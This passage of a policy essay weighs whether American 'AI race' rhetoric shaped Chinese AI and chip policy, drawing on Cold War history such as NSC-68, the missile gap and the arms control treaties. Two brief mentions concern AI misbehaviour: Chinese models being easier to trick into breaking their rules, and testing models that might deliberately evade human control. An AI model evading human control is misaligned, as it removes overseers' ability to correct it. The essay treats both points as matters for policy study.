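| April 2025: Xi's call for self-reliance in AI | DeepSeek's success, new tariffs, tighter chip controls | A Chinese success and American deeds |
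| Summer 2025: orders not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip | An American official's remark about addiction | American words, on top of Chinese aims |
| August 2025: the AI+ Initiative | The American AI Action Plan | Chinese aims |
| March 2026: a Five-Year Plan that mentions AGI | Years of chip controls, and lobbying by Chinese scientists | Chinese aims and American deeds |

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, later called it China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China's State Council published its AI plan two months after Ke Jie's defeat. National plans usually take longer than that to write, so the 2016 match is more likely to have prompted it. American fear of losing an AI race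 began in 2017 as a reaction to what the plan said.

That partly supports the framing's defenders. Americans had a real document to worry about, but China's goal in it was to become a leader in AI by 2030, not to dominate the world by building a superintelligence first.

Older Chinese drives to catch up had similar causes. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces several of them to shocks from abroad that showed what the Americans could do. The Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's favourite example of what a technological lead can do, persuaded Chinese leaders that their army was decades behind, and they ordered it to prepare for high-tech wars. An American spy plane that had to land on Hainan in 2001 and Snowden's documents in 2013 showed how thoroughly the United States could listen in. Bequelin thinks these episodes sped up the development of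 China's satellite navigation system and cyber forces.

The causes are harder to separate in early 2025. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it released R1 in January. At the Politburo session on AI that April, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, Xi urged a nationwide mobilisation for "self-reliance and self-strengthening". He had just seen a Chinese company come close to the Americans with fewer chips. Washington had also tightened its chip controls in January and raised tariffs sharply in April. Loud American talk about winning preceded the session too, so nobody can rule it out as an influence. But Xi asked for software and hardware that China could control, as one would expect of a leader worried about being cut off from foreign technology.

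AI+ is a better test of whether American rhetoric affects Chinese policy. The State Council released the plan a month after the White House published "Winning the Race", and after more than a year of American essays and speeches about who would reach AGI first. If that rhetoric had been drawing Beijing into the same race, the new national strategy was an obvious place for signs of it to appear. But the plan is about adopting AI, and Premier Li Qiang had already announced it in March 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared.

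AGI did enter the next Five-Year Plan, but Qian found that the wording resembles Chinese scientists' ideas more than anything said in Washington. The plan pairs general models with industry-specific ones, an approach that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had proposed in 2024 as the way to AGI. Zheng Nanning, another professor who works on AGI, had briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Many of these scientists follow American research closely, so American ideas about AGI may well have reached Beijing through them. But that would be imitation, and the self-fulfilling prophecy that critics describe works through fear.

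### The remark about addiction

The clearest case of American words changing Chinese conduct involves Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling it to China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark reminded people in China of the opium that Britain had forced on the country with gunboats. Phenomenal World reports that officials were so angry that they quickly told developers not to buy the chip. A few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

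In this case, the Americans had just loosened a restriction, and that alone should have pleased Beijing. But Lutnick had also revealed a plan to keep China dependent, and Chinese officials, who had wanted domestically made chips since 2014, had good reason to resist it. Lutnick did not mention democracy. China's response was also the opposite of racing, because it left the country's own laboratories with less computing power.

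The same thing happened with the stronger H200. After Washington allowed sales, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying, and Graylin cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that none had been sold by spring 2026. Turning such chips away suggests that Chinese officials are not sprinting to AGI, unless they think the race will last long enough for Chinese chips to catch up.

### Whether controls or speeches drove the push for chips

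Chan attributes China's chip drive mostly to American policy. He acknowledges the 2014 plan and the decades of effort before it, but says that two waves of controls put the programme "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and kept the most advanced Dutch chip-printing machines out of China. The Biden administration followed with limits on AI chips and chip-making tools in October 2022 and 2023. Chan writes that these sent "shockwaves" through the party and the state.

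The controls seem to have given private companies the same interest in Chinese chips that the state already had. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. The government had wanted domestic suppliers for years, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's better product. By 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the market. Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, and Chinese chipmakers hoped to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

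Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have built the industry anyway and that the controls gained time. Chan partly agrees, since he thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term even if they speed up Chinese chip-making later. The controls affect the danger of a race in two ways, because they made China more determined to catch up but less able to do so quickly.

Critics of the framing have a good reply, which is that it may have helped bring about the controls. The officials who prepared them were already talking about who would reach AGI first, and Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Shortly before the controls of 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible". If the framing made the controls politically possible, it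 alarmed Beijing indirectly.

The dates support only part of this. The restrictions on Huawei and on Dutch machines came before most officials were thinking about AGI, and the Trump administration justified them by citing espionage and military risk. But Transformer also reports that senior Biden officials grew increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, which was a month after the October 2022 controls. The Commerce Department publicly justified those controls by citing both advanced weapons and human rights abuses, so China's political system was part of its case. The United States would very likely have limited some chip sales to a military rival even without the framing. But the framing probably helped make the limits broader, and it has made them harder to lift.

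Events since 2025 should help separate the two causes, because American words stayed harsh while some of the controls loosened. Beijing did not relax, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls of its own on rare earths, the metals that chip and weapons makers need. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern of American controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect". The harsh words may have kept Beijing suspicious, but it is at least as likely that a government whose chip supply has been cut off once will not rely on the same supplier again. In that case, softer language now would do little to slow China's chip programme, even if harsher language helped to start it.

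### What people who argue for safety in China report

American rhetoric might also weaken the people inside China who want safeguards. The best-known account comes from the Chinese participant who told a meeting in Shanghai that the opening line of the American plan made their work very hard. Ng, who works on AI safety in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". This effect is plausible, because an official who proposes that Chinese companies slow down for safety has to explain why China should do so while the Americans announce that they intend to dominate.

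The remark in Shanghai warrants some caution because it reached the public through an American who already opposed the race narrative, and nobody has named the speaker. People in China also take a risk when they criticise their own government to foreigners, but not when they blame Washington. Someone whose proposals failed because the ministries wanted growth might therefore blame American rhetoric, either sincerely or out of prudence. On the other hand, people who work on safety in China know far better than any outsider what their opponents say in meetings, and a complaint about one sentence in one document is more specific than the official line usually is.

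Later events give the complaint only weak support. In November 2026, sixteen months after the American plan, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning's supporters were able to get it published while Trump was still talking about winning. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Safety advocates may find it easier to publish a warning than to get a company to delay a model.

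Safeguards in China might be weak for other reasons. Chan cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than American ones. VandeHei thinks the party worries most that someone will turn AI against it, and China's spy chief warned in September about threats to "political security". Drexel points out that some developing countries suspect safety rules are a way to hold them back, a suspicion Beijing has encouraged. So American warnings about catastrophe may cause Chinese safety advocates as much trouble as American talk of winning does.

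### The case that Beijing is pursuing its own aims

Drexel argues that the contest is "unavoidably already underway" and that cooperation has poor prospects because Beijing does not want it. He points to the Chinese state's huge purchases of surveillance technology, its sales of such systems abroad and its plans to lead in biotechnology. He worries that two equally capable countries would push each other to lower their standards. Like Aschenbrenner and Amodei, he concludes that the United States should get as far ahead as it can.

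Much of this is well supported. Bequelin, who dislikes the race framing, also traces China's ambitions to domestic causes. He goes back to Kang Youwei, a late-nineteenth-century reformer who concluded that Europe was strong because of its machines and that China could save itself by acquiring them. Mao promised in 1957 to catch up with the United States, and Deng Xiaoping put science at the centre of his reforms. The party's interest in surveillance comes from its fear of its own citizens. None of these aims came from an American essay about AGI, and China would still have them if the US government changed its tone.

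But these are aims for national strength and political control, and a country can have all of them without believing that the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world. VandeHei writes that both governments now agree that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades, but he cites no Chinese source for this. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about", and that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. But Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says that people who work on nuclear security find the idea hard to accept.

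Drexel also makes a point that helps the critics. He expects that either government would launch an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if it came to believe that some milestone in AI would bring it an outsized advantage. Americans who keep announcing that such a milestone exists give Beijing a reason to believe it. There is little sign that Beijing does. If it did, one would expect it to stop turning away American chips, gather its computing power for a few enormous training runs, and let its companies spend without worrying about a glut.

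## Cold War arms build-ups: exaggerated threats and real ones

Outsiders can't read the Chinese government's files, so they can only guess how much American talk has affected its plans. The Cold War is easier to study because both sides have opened some of their records and many officials have since explained what they were thinking. American leaders described the Soviet Union as an ideological enemy for most of four decades, and several times they believed it was much better armed than it was. But at other times the United States held back its arms build-up and the Soviet Union did not.

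### Freedom against slavery

On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the previous August, and Communists had since taken power in China. The review produced *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), a secret National Security Council report written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department and better known as *NSC 68*. It described a conflict between the idea of freedom and the "idea of slavery under the grim oligarchy of the Kremlin", and called for a large military build-up. Nitze reasoned that Soviet leaders would always want to destroy free societies because the mere existence of such societies threatened the Kremlin.

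Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the report's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, and he admitted in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth". George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor, disliked Soviet Communism as much as Nitze did but thought the report exaggerated the military danger. So seeing the Soviet Union as an ideological enemy did not by itself determine how many weapons an official wanted.

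Truman did not approve NSC 68 until September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South. The military's budget request then rose from less than $13 billion in spring 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, which credits the Korean War with clinching the report's acceptance. The war probably did more than Nitze's language to produce the money. But much of the money went to forces outside Korea that the fighting there did not require, including four more divisions for Europe. NSC 68 had already argued for a global build-up when the war made one politically possible.

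Some people who work on AI policy see NSC-68 as a model. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, writes that the "purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68" inspired its strategy for the United States and "the free world".

### The missile gap

The best-known exaggeration of the Cold War began with a count of Soviet bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the mistake in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA material. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence guessed that about twice as many existed, and by 1956 the official American estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was making them in batches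 of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

Before the two agencies settled their argument, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially crossed out "bombers", wrote "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the official estimate that December was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

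There was almost no direct evidence for either figure. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and cities in a surprise attack, worked out that this would take about 500 bombers, and concluded that the Soviet Union would build them. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts applied the same assumption to a different weapon. Here the belief that the Soviet Union was an implacable enemy did affect the estimates, because analysts relied on it in place of the evidence they lacked.

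By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. The table below uses figures from Bird and Bird's collection, and its second column gives the numbers the CIA worked out later.

| | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
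| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and when his son asked why, he said the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, which tells this story, also notes that Americans were comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build.

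Several groups of Americans benefited from high estimates. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would own most of it. Army and Navy intelligence, whose services competed with the Air Force for money, made much lower estimates from the same data, and these turned out to be closer to the truth. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, took the charge to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Dulles's staff had counted six ICBM tests and could find no others. Lanphier thought that a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles would have had to test them more often, so if the count was right, the official forecast had to be wrong. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly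 concluded that the forecast was wrong.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, although people often excuse Kennedy by saying he had not seen the secret intelligence. But Dulles can hardly have told him there was no gap, because a week later the CIA's preferred forecast was still 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963.

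Some people spread the alarm without appealing to ideology. In an influential 1959 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a surprise attack might destroy America's bombers on the ground, leaving it unable to retaliate. Kaplan thinks the article was so persuasive because it made the fear intellectually respectable, describing a mechanical balance that could tip rather than a Communist conspiracy. British analysts saw very similar raw intelligence and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, though their government was just as anti-Communist, so anti-Communism cannot explain the whole American error. Rivalry between the American armed services probably explains some of the rest.

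The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and in spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. By September 1961 the official American estimate, informed by both sources, was 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The actual number was four. The first Soviet ICBM needed an enormous launch site and fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The United States had been ahead in deployed ICBMs throughout.

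### What the United States built anyway

Soon after taking office in January 1961, before he knew whether the missile gap was real, Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States was building submarines for its Polaris missiles and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. He kept these programmes after the gap had disappeared. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called them a hedge against a future Soviet build-up.

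Domestic politics also influenced the number of missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest*, the journalist David Halberstam describes a meeting at which McNamara asked for 950 Minutemen. Kennedy's staff thought 450 would do as well, and McNamara agreed, but he said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The United States eventually built 1,000.

McNamara said in 1967 that the decision to build up American forces had been reasonable given what he knew in 1961, but that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also thought the build-up must have affected Soviet plans.

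It probably did. In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, and most historians think he also wanted a quick way to narrow the American lead. After the Cuban crisis the Soviet ICBM force grew rapidly, and by 1972 it had about 1,600 missiles to America's roughly 1,000, according to the general interviewed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

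Some of that growth would have happened anyway. An American estimate from October 1963, published by the U.S. State Department, reported 18 Soviet ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The Soviet Union had begun work on all 18 before December 1961, too early for most of them to be a response to Kennedy's programme. Penkovsky, who had exposed the bluff, also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

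### Groups that gain from a frightening enemy

The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for such episodes in *Myths of Empire* (1991), which examines why great powers so often expand or arm until they have provoked more enemies than they can handle. He argues that a few groups, such as armed services, arms makers and colonial businesses, gain a great deal from these policies, while the burden is spread thinly across everyone else. The groups agree to support one another's projects, so the country ends up doing more than any one of them wanted. To win over the public, they exaggerate threats and claim that only toughness will bring safety. Later leaders may grow up believing these claims and act on them even when nobody benefits any longer.

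Snyder thought this was worst in countries where a few interest groups shared power, such as Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s. He expected democracies to do better, because voters bear the burden and open debate exposes false claims.

The missile gap fits his account of who gains, but it gives some reason to doubt his confidence in democratic debate. Politicians competing for votes spread the claim that the gap existed. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted it, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, but he could not publish the evidence without revealing the secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Open debate corrects exaggerated threats much less well when the relevant facts are secret.

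The Soviet Union had interest groups too. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet generals, analysts and weapons designers in the last days of the Soviet state and soon afterwards. Several said that the arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, and that it opposed cuts because they would cause unemployment. American analysts had taken the resulting number of weapons as a sign of aggressive intentions. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the industry had so much power. But if the officials were right, part of the Soviet build-up had little to do with what Americans said or did.

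### The hydrogen bomb

Before Truman's decision of January 1950, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting every country to promise not to develop one. They thought nobody could perfect such a bomb without a test that others would detect. If the Soviet Union broke its promise, the United States would still have its atomic bombs and could start its own programme.

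The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory that designed American hydrogen bombs, defended this advice in *The Advisors* (1976). He argued that waiting would have been safe even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, because America would have caught up before the Soviet lead mattered. The dates give him some support, since the United States had more time than it thought. The Soviet Union tested a bomb comparable to the first American one three years after the Americans did, not ten months as often claimed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

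American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, though. By June 1948, more than 18 months before Truman's decision, Soviet physicists including Andrei Sakharov were studying a hydrogen bomb, as the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* recounts. Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the bomb and later became the country's most famous dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. Sakharov was not one of Stalin's advisers and was writing decades later, but he had seen the programme from the inside and had no reason to defend the arms race.

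Sakharov's judgement does not refute York's. Stalin might have gone ahead whatever Truman did, and Truman might still have been able to wait safely.

Soviet leaders also overestimated the threat they faced. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how they received such elaborate reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, that they inferred an intensive American effort to build a hydrogen bomb and strengthened their own. The American effort was still a small theoretical project at the time. Stolen technical papers, rather than American speeches, had misled them.

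### Biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of one side holding back and the other taking advantage. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In April 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

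Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while it developed weapons, some with the new techniques of genetic engineering. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it had existed.

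Hostile American language cannot easily explain this expansion, because it began during the détente of the early 1970s, when relations were better than at any time since the Second World War. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, found two other motives. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme. Leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, also told the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons. This argument was also a way to get money for a neglected science.

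The first of these motives is partly consistent with the spiral model, in which each side arms out of fear, because decades of enmity had made Soviet officials unwilling to believe a sincere renunciation. But a few years of warmer language and the destruction of weapons did not change their minds. Without inspections, they could not check their suspicion and had no reason to expect to be caught acting on it.

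### "When we cut, they build"

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, gave the best-known summary of the case against restraint when he told a House committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) denies that American programmes drove the arms race and reports finding no evidence that the Soviet Union matched American restraint. Many of the former American officials interviewed for the paper cited Brown's line.

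The record up to the mid-1970s mostly supports Brown. American military spending fell by about a third in real terms after its Vietnam peak in 1968, while Soviet spending kept rising. A 1969 estimate that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote put Soviet spending on long-range nuclear forces at $16–18 billion a year, about twice the American figure. In 1965 McNamara had said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to build a nuclear force as large as America's. For the rest of the decade American analysts, perhaps chastened by the missile gap, repeatedly forecast too few Soviet missiles.

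By the time Brown spoke, though, the pattern had changed. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, half its earlier rate, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. Meanwhile, Americans worried about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American ones in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year in the mid-1970s, but it ended up with fewer than half the projected number.

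Brown's remark also does not show that the Soviet Union ignored the United States. In the interviews published by Burr and Savranskaya, nearly all the former officials said they had believed the Americans were preparing to strike first. Even when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs, its leaders did not feel secure. A government that is always afraid will keep building whether its rival builds or cuts, and to outsiders it looks much like a government that wants to dominate. The Pentagon's history of the competition, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about either action-reaction cycles or relentless Soviet designs.

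### Size, timing and safety

The exaggerations in NSC 68 and the missile gap changed how much the United States built and how soon, but they did not start the rivalry. The Soviet Union already had the atomic bomb and was working on the hydrogen bomb when Nitze wrote NSC 68, and it kept building weapons in the 1970s, when American language was milder. Kennedy sped up his missile programmes about six months before the intelligence agencies corrected their estimate. If he had waited, he would still have wanted a force that could survive an attack, but it would have been easier to argue for 450 Minutemen instead of 1,000.

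The fear of Soviet missiles also reduced safety. The Air Force began flying some of its bombers around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these planes broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of its two bombs from exploding. Other crashes scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, after which the Air Force ended the flights. The Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs by then, which made the precaution easier to justify, but it had hardly any when the flights began. Kaplan adds that the Air Force had its own reasons to like the flights, which were good for pilots' morale and wore out old bombers sooner.

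A real missile gap could be just as dangerous as an exaggerated one. In October 1960 the Soviet Union was hurrying to test the ICBM that would replace its clumsy first model. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of its missile forces, wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution in November, and he kept technicians working around a fuelled missile that had developed faults. It exploded on the pad and killed about a hundred people, including Nedelin. Khrushchev's boasts may have added to the pressure, but the Soviet Union was behind the United States and would have had reason to hurry even without them.

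## Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other's arsenals, but they also negotiated limits on them. Between 1963 and 1987 they signed a series of agreements on nuclear weapons and military accidents, while each still described the other's political system as a danger to the world. Critics of casting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy say this framing makes agreements with the rival look naive or disloyal. If ideological hostility reliably had that effect, the two governments would have signed few of these agreements.

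| Agreement | Main terms | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | An international authority controls atomic energy, and the United States then gives up its bombs | International inspectors |
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow | No checks needed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Instruments outside the other's territory |
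| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and countries with them do not help | International inspectors in the countries without them |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Warships and aircraft stop harassing each other | The crews' own reports, reviewed at yearly meetings |
| ABM Treaty, May 1972 | At most two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site | Satellites and other intelligence |
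| SALT I Interim Agreement, May 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections |

### An offer from the country in front

The failed attempt came before the Cold War had fully set in. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere and look for secret work in every country. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan had the Americans reduce their stock of bombs in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and destroy the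 existing ones within three months.

Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. On December 30 the commission approved his report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union still had a veto in the Security Council, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that this was enough to stop the plan.

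Hostile language explains little of the Baruch Plan's failure. Baruch presented the bomb as a danger to everyone and told the delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead". The Department of Energy attributes the Soviet abstention to the loss of the veto and to the plan's failure to ban the bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build more. These terms gave Stalin good reason to refuse, regardless of what the Americans called him, though he might have refused a fairer plan too, since his crash programme was already under way.

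Amodei's entente strategy and Aschenbrenner's bargain would also have the leading country secure its position before sharing anything. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to object as the Soviet Union did, and writes that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### What the two enemies managed to sign

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Time reports that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer the next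 year, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and Moscow said it might accept two or three.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not close a seemingly small gap of four or five inspections a year. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept. Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, where many members suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat.

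The solution was to leave out underground tests. Western governments had long been willing to accept this, according to ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' recollections. Khrushchev took up the idea on July 2, 1963. When the American and British negotiators met him in Moscow on July 15, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to a cable in the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The negotiators finished the text in 12 days. Distrust had made the agreement much narrower but had not prevented it.

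The two governments found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. They submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, while American troops were fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow supplied. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. That same year, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, although they were racing each other to the Moon. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* cites the treaty as an example of cooperation that came out of that race.

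The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more immediate danger. Soviet and American ships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships on successive days in May 1967. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and barred crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy could see for itself whether the other was following these rules. Naval officers from the two sides met every year to review the previous year's incidents, and they kept meeting during most of the years of poor relations that followed.

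The other two agreements of May 1972 limited the arsenals themselves. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might dare to strike first, so the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. The SALT I agreement froze missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. That preserved the Soviet lead in ICBMs, which Washington accepted because it had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

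The INF Treaty was the first to make the superpowers reduce their nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 of these as American and 1,846 as Soviet, so the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many.

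The INF Treaty's inspections were far more intrusive than anything Khrushchev had refused. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), American ambassador Steven Steiner reports that Americans carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days. Over 13 years they carried out 540, and the other side 311. The Americans also stationed inspectors permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets did the same at Magna in Utah.

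The factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked much like part of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors measured what left the factory and later used X-rays to look inside the containers.

### Helping an enemy keep its weapons safe

The United States also told the Soviet Union about a way to make Soviet weapons safer. In 1962 Kennedy ordered the military to fit American nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a bomb. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon lawyer named John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet officials to learn about the locks and copy them.

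The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case and three later ones in his 2024 article "Keep your enemies safer". A state has a selfish reason to help a rival in this way, because the rival's unauthorised launch could start a war that destroys both countries. Ding argues that whether such help succeeds depends partly on how complex the technology is. A speech was enough to convey the idea of a coded lock, but more complicated safety systems depend on practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together, which requires much more trust and access.

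Chinese specialists asked for help with similar locks in the 1990s, and Washington refused. Relations with China were far less dangerous then than relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1962, so the degree of hostility cannot explain the difference. American officials worried more that helping China would reveal secrets than they had about McNaughton's general description.

In 1971 the superpowers formally committed to part of this idea. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

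The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share ways of testing whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. As with the locks, each country would benefit if the other caught a dangerous fault. But unlike the locks, which did not make bombs more powerful, techniques that make an AI model more reliable also make it more useful. A government that believes it is in a race would have to decide which safety methods it could share without helping its rival win.

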